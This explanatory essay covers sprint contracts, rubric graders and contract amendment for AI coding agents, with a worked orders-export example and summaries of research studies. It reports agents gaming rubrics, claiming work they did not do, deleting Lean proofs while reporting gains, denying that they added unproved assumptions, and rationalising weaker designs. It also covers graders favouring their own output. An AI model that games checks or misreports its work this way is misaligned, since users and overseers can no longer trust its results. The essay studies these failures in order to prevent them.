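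*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much harm a weighted sum can do. Researchers trained a small language model to answer medical questions and rewarded it for each criterion its answers met. Its score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers recovered a third of the loss when they grouped the criteria, without rewording them, so that an answer had to meet every one in a group. They recovered almost none by making the answers shorter.

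Training puts far more pressure on a model than a few rounds of repair do, so the effect in a contract loop should be weaker. But the incentive existed before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, removing the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points on average, while naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3.

Averages can also hide how an agent reached its result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) stopped counting runs as successes if the agent had broken the required procedure. One success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58 and another from 0.68 to 0.16.

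With hard thresholds, a single mistake by the grader can fail good work. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office requests, a model judge failed 16 of the 202 criteria that human annotators had passed, or 8%. At that rate, if the mistakes were independent, a perfect export would fail at least one of its eight criteria 48% of the time, and a perfect level editor would fail at least one of its 27 criteria 89% of the time. The real rates may be lower, because the sample was stratified by the judge's verdict and probably contained more failures than usual. Still, it is safer to reserve hard thresholds for checks that a program can decide, such as whether the ledger accepts the file. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives model-judged criteria less than 1% of its total weight.

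A program can also be too strict. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes correct work that failed because the file lacked a required field. Its method can overturn such a failure if the values are right, unless the task asked for that format. An export with the wrong date format would still fail, because the contract requires the ledger to accept the file.

### A rubric from the user

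Outcomes leaves out the negotiation. The user describes the deliverable for the agent and writes a rubric for a separate grader, which scores each criterion independently. As Anthropic's documentation explains, the grader works in its own context window, so the writing agent's choices don't influence it. Each evaluation cycle ends with one of five results:

| Result | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
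| Satisfied | The agent stops |
| Needs revision | The agent gets the grader's explanation and tries again |
| Maximum iterations reached | The agent stops after a closing message, with no further grading |
| Failed | The agent stops because the rubric does not fit the deliverable, for example because it contradicts the description |
| Interrupted | The user has stopped the work |

The default limit is three iterations, and the user can raise it to 20. A user who checks only whether the agent has stopped might mistake work that ran out of attempts for work that passed.

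In *Outcomes*, a tutorial for the feature, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric required seven topics and a check of every citation. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges, a type of electricity fee, and cited a news article for a charging company's quarterly loss. The second draft cited a press release from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website, and the grader rejected it because the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed about 13 minutes after the start.

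Both rejections depended on distinctions the user had written into the rubric. The original task required only "named-operator economics", and the news article would have satisfied that.

But the grader also missed a violation of the rubric, which required each quotation to support its claim. The final quotation for the company's loss is only the heading of a financial table and contains no loss figure. The grader had confirmed that the words were on the page, which is easier than judging whether they support the claim.

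Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that task success was up to 10 points higher with Outcomes than with an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement does not give the number of tasks or specify whether those percentages are percentage points or relative increases.

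These figures measure the combined effect of the rubric and the grading loop. Some of the gain probably comes from the rubric alone, since in Anthropic's design experiments the generator produced better first drafts when it could see the criteria. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give the agent the rubric with and without a grader. The figures also don't measure the effect of negotiating a contract, because Outcomes has no such step.

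### Why graders approve too much

Nowicki and Bhat warn that the "default failure mode is a grader that approves everything". If a rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and approve the brief without opening a source. They recommend requiring evidence, such as a specific figure or a page the grader has fetched. They argue that a grader that is too strict adds an extra round, but one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version in place.

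Larger studies confirm that graders tend to err towards approval. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models to judge 1,019 recorded runs in which agents operated computers and phones. Human annotators had already established which runs succeeded. Accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every judge and made up two-thirds of all errors. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 69.7% on a set of hard cases, many of them failed runs that looked like successes.

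The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as running the same judge again (6% to 9%). The text was still useful, since accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it. These judges had no tools and could not inspect the computer, so an evaluator that can open the application has better evidence than they did.

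A case in *GAUGE* (2026) shows the difference between rating a conversation and checking its result. A customer asked a shop's agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple one in size S. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the customer left satisfied. A model judge gave the conversation seven out of seven, and a human panel gave it 5.5. A check of the shop's records gave it zero because the agent had left one of the orders unchanged.

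An evaluator that can operate an application can still misjudge it. In *EvoWeb* (2026), an evaluator operated web applications in a browser, and people reviewed 300 of its tests. Its verdicts matched theirs 95% of the time when screenshots and recorded actions were enough to decide, but only 38.5% of the time in the 39 cases where people had to inspect the application themselves. The evaluator may have tested too superficially, as Anthropic's early versions did.

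Overall accuracy can conceal leniency. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the chance of accepting bad work as

P(false acceptance) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong)

How often an evaluator approves faulty work is worth measuring directly. *ShellBench*'s judge agreed with the human annotators on 90% of criteria, but it passed 12 of the 76 criteria that they had failed, or 16%. A team can estimate this rate for its own evaluator by giving it work with known faults, such as the original orders export, and counting how often it approves.

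### Models grading their own work

In Anthropic's harness, Claude both builds and evaluates. The grader in Outcomes also runs on the same model as the writer. Two studies from 2026 suggest that using the same model for both roles is itself a source of bias.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the kind of grading a contract uses, where a judge model answers yes or no for each criterion. They used criteria that a program can check and measured how often a judge passed a criterion that the work had failed. They divided each judge's rate for its own work by its rate for work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

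GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it was a very accurate judge that rarely passed other models' failures. It may also write code whose faults are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared cases of similar difficulty, the ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with data. On simple instructions such as "use no commas", most judges' ratios were only slightly above 1, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

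Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more favouritism than asking about them all together, although it is otherwise a sensible way to get consistent answers. A vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. For programming criteria, a simpler remedy is for the evaluator to run the test instead of reading the code and predicting whether it would pass, as the judges did.

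Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own author

Lower ranks are better, so a positive number means a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight models did this, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. The average was about the same without a rubric, at 1.26.

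Scores, which matter more for a contract, were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, Opus 5 gave its own 0.02 more, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 less. A team therefore can't correct a model's scores for its own work by subtracting a fixed amount. The doctors' review was incomplete, so the study measures only disagreement among models, and the authoring model may sometimes have been right.

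### What a separate context contributes

buddyMe's best-known figure on grader bias is an inflation of 0.12. In an early version, the agent doing the work and the evaluator shared one client, the component that connects to a language model and keeps the conversation. Wang and colleagues say that scores were too high by 0.12 on average, and that separate clients eliminated the bias and brought scores closer to those of human experts. An error of that size would turn 0.70 into the travel guide's 0.82.

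For the 0.12 result, the paper doesn't report the number of tasks, the spread of the scores, the experts' ratings or whether both roles used the same model in the early version. In the reported experiments, DeepSeek-v4-pro did the work and GLM-5.1 evaluated it. If separating the roles also introduced the second model, the 0.12 would reflect both changes.

The direction of the effect is plausible. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that seeing the reasoning behind an answer misled judges in much the same way whether or not they had just written the answer. But a fresh context may not help much on its own. In a corrected analysis, Song found that reviewers in a new session scored 28.6% on finding planted errors, compared with 27.1% for those in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). An evaluator probably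 gains more from new evidence, such as the ledger's response, than from a clean context.

### Checking the orders export

The evaluator for the export gets a copy of the shop's database that includes the test week, and a test ledger that already holds the previous week's invoices. It runs the script and loads the file into the ledger. The ledger rejects the dates, so the work fails even though all the rows and amounts are right. The evaluator sends back the ledger's error message and the line of the import template that specifies the date format.

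After the repair, the evaluator reads the entries from the ledger and ignores the generator's summary. It finds $80, $25, −$10 and $60, which add up to the $155 in the billing report. It runs the script again to check that the folder still holds one file with the same contents. Then it tries a week without activity, and the script produces only the header row.

The contract also requires a file by 07:00 every Monday. The evaluator can inspect the schedule and trigger a run with a simulated clock, but it can't observe the Monday run on the real server, so it marks that criterion as unverified. The clerk checks the folder the following Monday before she loads the ledger at 07:30.

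## Work that meets only the wording, and contracts that must change

A script can pass all eight criteria for the orders export and still fail to give the clerk what they need. Suppose the ledger rejects a second row for an invoice it already holds, and the generator gets round this by giving the late $10 refund an invented invoice number. The ledger imports the file and shows four entries and the right total of $155, but the clerk can't match the refund to its invoice. No criterion mentions invoice numbers, because nobody expected an agent to make one up.

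Adding a criterion would fix that. In other cases the agreed criteria are wrong, and an agent that follows them will deliver the wrong thing. A harness therefore has to enforce the contract and allow it to change, without letting the agent change it just to get its work accepted.

### How agents talk themselves out of a requirement

The invented invoice number exploits a gap in the text. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe a related fault, in which the text is clear enough and the agent reads it loosely. An agent shows specification satisficing when three things happen:

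1. It considers a design that meets a stated requirement.
2. It commits to another design that it has considered and that does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts this design for a reason that does not follow from the task description.

"Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on a good enough option. Wang and Zhang distinguish it from reward hacking, where a system exploits a test or score it can observe. When an agent satisfices, it can't see whether its choice is right, and it believes the choice is acceptable.

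One worked case comes from cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to keep the fields that convert successfully when others fail. A method called "refine" should then return a new result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. It then rejected this on the grounds that a field still missing from the new data would lose its original error, which the task never mentioned. Instead, it merged all the old input with all the new data, which can overwrite fields that were already fine. Its reasoning described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, and the task counted as failed. A corrected version kept both the good fields and the error, so the agent did not need to give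 up the requirement.

To see how often this happens, Wang and Zhang asked agents about their plans on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105. The table counts the choices by reason and adds an invented equivalent for the orders export:

| Reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | In the orders export |
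| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 | "One row per invoice" allows one row for two small invoices |
| Some cases will not arise | 22 | 95 | Nobody refunds an invoice from an earlier week |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 | A total within a dollar of the billing report will do |
| The requirement conflicts with another | 13 | 23 | The file can't be both complete and on time, so Sunday night can go |

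These reports are the agents' own accounts of what they meant to do, including choices they were still unsure about, and are not confirmed failures. Without any intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 47.1% of the tasks in which it reported such a choice and 40.9% of the others, so a report is a poor predictor of whether the work will fail.

Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, intervenes just before the agent writes code. The agent first receives a message, supposedly from the task's maintainers, saying that they may revise the description and asking where it has concluded that it could handle a requirement differently. An agent that is satisfied with its choice would see no mistake to report, but it can still give advice. A second message then discloses that the first did not come from the maintainers and that the task has not changed. The agent lists the alternatives to each choice, checks them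 against the description and decides.

SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. Two other models gained 3.8 and 5.5 points on the same benchmark. Several rounds of ordinary self-review raised GPT-5.6-Luna's rate to only 46.24%, at more than twice the cost. Having the model check its output against a list of the requirements made no difference. This is discouraging for contracts, because a generator does roughly the same thing when it checks its work against the criteria before handing it over.

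The advisory role seems to matter most. In a single run of each variant, SATISFIX solved 49.6% of the tasks, while a version that asked the same question directly solved 43.4%, the same as the unaided agent. The difference is only seven tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse with SATISFIX on tasks where it reconsidered three or more choices, succeeding in 44.4% of cases, compared with 54.2% without it. Wang and Zhang suspect that by then the agent had built its whole plan on those choices.

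A sprint contract could use the same question without the pretence, because the parties really can revise the criteria. Before building, the generator would list every criterion it thinks should change and say why. The evaluator and the user wouldn't have to accept its suggestions, but they would learn which criteria it is likely to depart from.

### Stating the rules and enforcing them

In *OPAL*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates the effect of writing rules down from the effect of enforcing them. Their agent, Claude Opus 4.8, improved libraries of mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each task was to reduce a number, such as the length of the code, the computation needed to check it or the count of duplicated theorems.

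An agent could shorten a mathematical library most quickly by deleting the mathematics, so the researchers wrote a contract that specifies what the agent must keep, and a program enforces it. The project's main theorems must keep their exact statements, the agent may not replace a proof with a placeholder, the project must still compile, and the agent may not remove anything unless the task allows it. The agent may rewrite everything else, which is most of the code.

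The researchers ran 30 tasks under three conditions, then checked every result against the full contract. A false gain is a result that passed the condition's own scoring but fails the full contract.

| Condition | Accepted | False gains | Genuine gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| Rules shown, not enforced | 27 | 2 | 25 |
| Rules shown and enforced | 26 | 0 | 26 |

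Stating the rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The agent produced 11 more genuine gains when it knew what it had to preserve, so the rules redirected its effort as well as exposing bad results. Better measuring tools helped much less. In a related test, agents without the contract passed the full check in 33% to 53% of tasks, depending on their tools, compared with 87% when they also had the contract.

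The totals of 25 and 26 differ by one task, and the researchers ran each task only once, so the experiment gives no evidence that enforcement makes an agent produce more good work. Enforcement is useful for telling good results from bad ones. The zero in the last row is true by definition, since that condition accepts only what passes the contract. Among the runs without a contract, false and genuine gains both ranged from 0.04% to 100%. In 12 of the 13 false cases, the agent finished on its own and reported success. In one of those 12, it shortened part of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 30%, mostly by replacing proofs with placeholders and deleting 265 declarations. A user who relied on the reported number or the agent's summary would have accepted that result.

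Enforcing the contract also catches breaches that look accidental. In the main run of 162 tasks, all with the contract in force, the agent removed 34 of 36 duplicated theorems from one project by pointing the code to identical versions elsewhere. Some of those versions relied on calculations that Lean's core checker never repeats, so a protected theorem came to depend on eight new unproved assumptions. In its final report on one of its two attempts, the agent stated that it had introduced none.

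The figure of 13 may be somewhat too high. In five of those cases, the only decisive finding was that the agent had deleted something without permission, but the agent had never seen the rule against doing so, and human maintainers routinely delete unused lemmas. Without those five, eight of the 27 accepted results would still be false.

For a sprint contract, this suggests showing the generator every criterion and running the final check where the generator can't interfere with it. In OPAL, the agent could measure its own progress, but a separate program rebuilt the project and computed the score outside the agent's workspace. The evaluator for the orders export should likewise load the file into its own copy of the test ledger.

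Strict enforcement can also block useful changes. OPAL's contract rejects an edit that replaces a protected theorem with a more general one, and it treats renaming a declaration as deleting it. A mathematician might welcome either change. A harness therefore needs a proper way to amend its contract, especially when it enforces that contract strictly.

### Why no contract covers everything

Economists have studied this problem for decades under the name of incomplete contracts. Tirole (1999) noted that almost all of them would agree that real contracts look incomplete, although the field had no consensus on how to model this.

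*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of a supplier that keeps to the wording of its contract. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract with it. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to define purity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it.

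Hart and his co-author Sanford Grossman concluded that the critical question is who has the right to decide matters the contract leaves out. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016) write in *Popular information*, the prize committee's plain-language summary, that if the parties can't specify what to do in future eventualities, they must specify who decides when they disagree. By that standard, buddyMe's forced adoption after three rounds gives the right to decide to the generator, which is an odd choice.

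Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the theory to AI. They compare a contract with a reward function, the formula that assigns a value to each thing an AI system might do, and argue that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Several of those reasons carry over to a sprint contract:

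| Why contracts have gaps | In the orders export |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody thinks of the case | The accounts team replaces its ledger |
| Covering the case costs more than it is worth | The shop might one day sell in a second currency |
| Nobody can check the term at a reasonable cost | The next developer should find the script easy to change |
| The parties expect to know more later | How the clerk wants to handle refunds at the end of the year |

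The last reason differs from the others because the parties leave the gap deliberately. If they expect to learn more, they may do better to write a short contract now and plan to renegotiate than to settle everything on poor information. This supports using small sprints, with a new agreement for each.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the case of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't account for vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it, because she knows she would otherwise have to pay for it or would damage her reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some similar way to consult norms from outside the task.

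That work predates today's language models, which have learned much common sense from text and would probably avoid breaking the vase. But a model's training text can't have included how this accounts team treats late refunds, so general norms will fill some gaps in a contract but not those that depend on local practice.

Adding more criteria does not always help either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs in which only some tasks can be measured. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, if a contract has thirty criteria for the file and none for the script, the agent may produce a perfect file with a script that nobody can maintain. When an important quality is hard to measure, it may be wiser to leave out a few minor criteria and have a person look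 at the result.

The power plant depends on the mine next door, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call the hold-up problem. The analogy fails here because present-day agents do not ask for payment before they accept a new criterion. The greater danger with agents is that the contract is too easy to amend.

### Three ways of changing course

buddyMe pauses at checkpoints, typically after an important construction step. The framework gives a language model the results so far and the remaining steps, and the model decides whether to rebuild the plan. In the travel-guide task, both checkpoints left the plan alone. Wang and colleagues describe no way to revise the requirement document itself at a checkpoint. If the accounts team changed its ledger, the agent could find a new route to the old file, and the evaluator would still grade that file against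 the old criteria.

Story2Proposal changes the contract itself. In this system, which Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Story2Proposal*, built to write scientific papers, the contract lists the figures and tables the paper needs, the section in which each belongs, and rules for checking them. Evaluating agents review every section as another agent writes it. If *C*ₜ is the contract at stage *t* and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the evaluators' comments, the next version is

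*C*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*C*ₜ, {*r*₁, *r*₂, …})

For instance, if a section mentions a figure without explaining it, the update may require later sections to include a descriptive paragraph. An update can alter existing constraints as well as add new ones, but the published algorithm has no step in which a person approves the change. The algorithm also doesn't send the section that prompted the new rule back to the writer, so that section isn't revised until another agent revises the whole paper.

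Expert reviewers gave Story2Proposal's papers an average score of 6.145, compared with 3.963 for papers generated from a single prompt. Qian and colleagues did not test a version with a fixed contract, so it is unclear whether updating the contract contributed to the higher score. They also acknowledge that the contract may not be updated when the evaluators miss a weakness.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a user of Outcomes can interrupt the work and define a new outcome with a new rubric, while the session keeps the history of the old one. This is crude, but it rightly leaves the decision to the user, because the agent can't soften a rubric that only the user submits. However, the user has to notice when a change is needed and work out which earlier results still count.

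Scrum has a similar rule for extreme cases. *When to Cancel the Sprint* (2025) explains that only the product owner may cancel a sprint, and only if its goal has become obsolete. For smaller surprises, the developers renegotiate the scope with the product owner without changing the goal.

### A procedure for amendments

A workable procedure can combine these elements. No study described here has tested the combination, so it rests on reasoning from the cases above.

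Anyone may propose an amendment, including the generator, which is often the first to discover that a criterion is impossible. The proposal includes the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the evidence. The old version stays in force until somebody approves the change. As with the original contract, silence does not count as approval, and the generator can build the undisputed parts in the meantime.

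Who has to approve depends on what would change:

| Change | Who approves |
| --- | --- |
| A test becomes clearer or stricter, and the required result stays the same | The generator and the evaluator |
| The required result changes | The person who knows the need, here the clerk |
| The purpose of the work disappears | The user, who ends the contract |

If the two agents disagree about which row applies, the clerk decides.

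After approval, the evaluator gives the contract a new version number and tests the work again. Evidence gathered under the old version does not automatically count under the new one. A change can break things that worked before, as it did in eight of the 72 programs in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, so retesting only the amended criterion can miss new failures. It is safest to run every automatic check, but the evaluator can limit checks that need a person to the criteria that depend on the changed part.

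It is harder to tell whether a change is justified or is an attempt to make the contract fit the existing work. The best guide is where the reason for the change comes from. A notice that the ledger has changed would justify an amendment even if the generator had not written any code, but the current script's inability to meet a criterion would not. The evaluator can also check whether the current work fails the old criterion and passes the new one, which would be grounds for suspicion.

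That pattern is a reason to look closer, not proof of a bad amendment, because criteria can be wrong. The current version of SWE-bench Pro corrects task descriptions that had contradicted their own tests, as Wang and Zhang mention. An amendment that would turn failing work into passing work should therefore need evidence from outside the work. The four reasons that agents gave for satisficing each suggest what to ask for:

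- If the generator claims that a requirement can mean something else, the person who stated it can say what they meant.
- If it claims that a case will not arise, past records can show whether it ever has.
- If it claims that a weaker version is good enough, the person who will use the result decides.
- If it claims that two requirements conflict, it should produce an input for which no result could meet both.

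It may also help to show the approver an example of what each wording would produce, without saying which one the current work satisfies. If she knows, she may agree to that wording just to avoid a delay.

### When the ledger changes

Suppose the orders export has passed its tests and is scheduled for its first Monday run. On Thursday the clerk reports that the accounts team will switch to a new ledger layout over the weekend. The new layout has two amount columns, one for the sum invoiced and one for refunds, instead of a single net amount.

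Nothing in the harness would have revealed this. The test ledger still has the old layout, so every check would continue to pass until the real import failed on Monday. The clerk attaches the new import template, and the generator proposes the amendment:

| Criterion | Old wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The test copy of the ledger imports the file | The test copy uses the new layout |
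| 4 | The $40 invoice appears as $25 | It appears as $40 invoiced and $15 refunded |
| 5 | The late refund appears as a row of −$10 | It appears as a row with $10 refunded and nothing invoiced |
| 6 | The amounts add up to $155 | Invoiced minus refunded comes to $155 |

The arithmetic still works, since the test week has $180 of invoices and $25 of refunds. The clerk approves because the required file is changing, and adds that the new wording applies from this Monday's file onwards. She also has the generator add the missing criterion that a late refund must carry the number of the original invoice.

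The generator revises the script, and the new test ledger rejects the row for the late refund. The generator then proposes a second amendment, to leave late refunds out of the file. It argues that this will do no harm because the accounts team used to enter them by hand.

The evaluator finds that the current script fails the contract but would pass the amended criterion 5. The accounts team's notice does not concern late refunds, and the case for the amendment is the familiar argument that a weaker version is good enough. The proposal would also break criterion 6, because the total would rise to $165. The evaluator therefore looks for the cause of the rejection and finds that the new template requires an empty cell in a row without an invoiced amount, where the script had written a zero.

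The contract stays as it is, and the generator corrects the script. The evaluator then reruns every check, including those the new layout did not affect.

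## Comparison with other ways of specifying work first

A software team twenty years ago would have recognized most of the orders contract. Programmers have long had ways to define "done" before they write code, and teams that use agents have added several more.

### Four older practices

In *Canon TDD*, Beck describes the test-driven development workflow he first demonstrated in 1995. A programmer lists every case that the new behaviour should cover, then turns exactly one of them into a runnable test. They change the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, tidy the design if they want to, and repeat until nothing is left on the list. This catches code that does not do what the programmer meant, as well as changes that break something that used to work. It can't catch the programmer's own misunderstanding of what was wanted. For example, a programmer who wrongly believed that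 the accounts team wanted orders would write tests about orders.

Beck wants the full list of cases at the start, but he considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests before making any of them pass, because the first one may overturn a decision that all the others rely on. A sprint contract also settles every criterion before any code exists, but a contract that describes behaviour is closer to Beck's list than to his tests, so his objection applies less to it. The bigger difference is that the programmer can add to Beck's list at any time without asking anyone. Beck also warns against copying a program's output into the test as the expected answer, because the test then no longer double-checks the program. The orders contract avoids this by taking the weekly total from the billing report.

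Dan North developed behaviour-driven development because programmers he taught test-driven development kept asking where to start and what to test. *Behavior Modification* (North, 2006) describes how to write a requirement as a short story that names a role, a feature and a benefit. The story's acceptance criteria follow a fixed pattern: *given* some initial state, *when* an event occurs, *then* ensure some outcomes. For example, given an account overdrawn past its limit and a valid card, when the customer requests cash, then the cash machine displays a rejection and dispenses nothing. North's program JBehave could run such criteria as tests.

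The conversation behind the criteria matters as much as their form. In *What's in a Story?*, North describes an analyst talking to the person who cares about the feature, a tester working out which scenarios matter, and a developer estimating the work and suggesting alternatives. They should end up with a shared definition of "done" and avoid the complaint "that's not what I asked for".

Suppose someone had written the orders request as a user story: "As an accounts clerk, I want a weekly CSV export of customer orders, so that I can load the week's sales into the ledger." The story identifies the person to ask and mentions the ledger. North notes that a feature sometimes doesn't deliver its stated benefit, which usually means that a story is missing. Here, an export of orders would not have let the clerk load the week's sales into the ledger, and a developer who asked what the ledger accepts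 would have learned this in minutes.

Scrum's Definition of Done is a quality standard that applies to every piece of work. Under the Scrum Guide, work that misses the standard can't be released or even presented at the review that closes the sprint, and it goes back on the list of pending work. Every team must meet the organisation's standard as a minimum, or write its own if there isn't one. A typical definition might require tests, documentation and a second developer's review. It catches half-finished work, but it would have passed the original orders export because it includes nothing specific to a request. The general rules that Dhuri tested, such as storing money as whole cents, serve a similar purpose for agents.

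Bertrand Meyer's design by contract works on a much smaller scale, usually a single routine in a program. Meyer (1992) explains it with a courier. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than two metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. Eiffel Software's tutorial calls the client's obligation a precondition and the supplier's a postcondition. A class invariant applies to a whole class, a group of related routines and data. The program can check all three as it runs. This also helps locate faults, because a broken precondition points to the caller and a broken postcondition to the routine.

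A sprint contract usually puts obligations on only one side. The orders contract requires a complete file by 07:00 on Monday, but it does not require the shop to have entered all of the week's invoices by then. If somebody enters Sunday's invoices on Monday afternoon, the script will miss them and appear to be at fault. A one-line precondition requiring the shop to enter the invoices by the deadline would fix this.

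Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule says that in a fully spelled-out contract between honest parties, the listed constraints are the only relevant ones, so a client who satisfies them is entitled to the benefits. The rule rarely applies to sprint contracts, because hardly any of them are fully spelled out. A generator therefore can't use it to defend the late refund with an invented invoice number, even though that file met every written criterion.

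### Specifications, feature lists and plans for agents

In specification-driven development, a written specification guides the code that an agent writes. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes two of the best-known tools. GitHub's Spec Kit turns a prompt into a specification, a technical plan, a list of tasks and then code, and a person reviews each result before the next stage begins. Amazon's Kiro takes the user through requirements, design and tasks in much the same way.

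Piskala also classifies teams by what they do with the specification once the code is written. "Spec-first" teams stop maintaining it, while "spec-anchored" teams update it as the code changes. In the most radical version, "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification and a machine regenerates the code. A sprint contract is spec-first, because it has served its main purpose once the evaluator accepts the work.

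Spec-driven development has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all first committed in 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven development tools, and examined 266 active and popular repositories. Developers mostly used specifications for large tasks and new features, and skipped them for bugs, small changes and urgent fixes. An estimated 77.6% of specifications included details of how to build the software, although the guidance in the two most popular tools is to leave those out.

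The most important finding for sprint contracts is that most people who used the tools, as opposed to building them, read specifications only in part or delegated the review to other agents. In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments. These figures don't capture who read a file without commenting or what a team discussed elsewhere, but together with the interviews they suggest that the human review in the official workflow is often cursory.

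A specification can also have all the expected sections but give little guidance. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which agents wrote both the specifications and the code. Of the specifications, 86% included acceptance criteria and 85% stated what was out of scope. But 14% were committed together with the code they described, so there is no record that they came first. One prompt read simply "you can write the spec", and in one project 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders.

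*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the tools, whose templates don't help developers judge whether they have written enough or written it clearly enough. It offers 40 practices to address this. A majority of the 15 practitioners consulted endorsed every one, but that does not show that the practices lead to better software.

It is still unclear whether specifications improve the code. Most of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees found agents more reliable with specifications, but could not separate this effect from the improvement in models over the same period. One team on Reddit compared specification-driven runs with direct prompting. The specification-driven runs took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, and the team could not prove that the code was better.

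Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a specification may come from the developer working out the goal before handing over the task. They propose testing this by giving agents the same tasks under three conditions: with a specification, with a specification that somebody wrote but the agent never sees, and with none. If people benefit mainly from putting their own intentions into words, two agents that negotiate a sprint contract between themselves will miss most of that benefit.

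Before the sprint contract, Anthropic used a feature list. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a harness in which an initializer agent expands the user's request into a long file of features, each with steps for testing it. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the agent wrote more than 200 features for a clone of the claude.ai website and marked every one "passes: false". In each later session, an agent chooses one failing feature, builds it, tests it in a browser and changes the flag if the test succeeds. An agent that starts with no memory of earlier sessions can therefore see what remains to be done. The file is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

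In this arrangement, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, and no second agent reviews the list before work begins. Prabaker and Wilson recall that the initializer could list hundreds of features and commit later sessions to its design mistakes. The later harness addressed these problems by adding an evaluator and by settling the details of each chunk just before work on it started.

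Plan modes are the lightest of these practices. A user who approves a plan agrees to a list of changes, but not necessarily to what would count as success. In TiGanEval, plan modes did not raise any model's success rate.

### What an opposing reader adds

Prabaker and Wilson contrast the sprint contract with a fixed plan file that an agent follows. The contract has "an opposing reader who can reject an inadequate definition of done". This is the most distinctive claim for the method, and one of North's examples shows why such a reader is useful.

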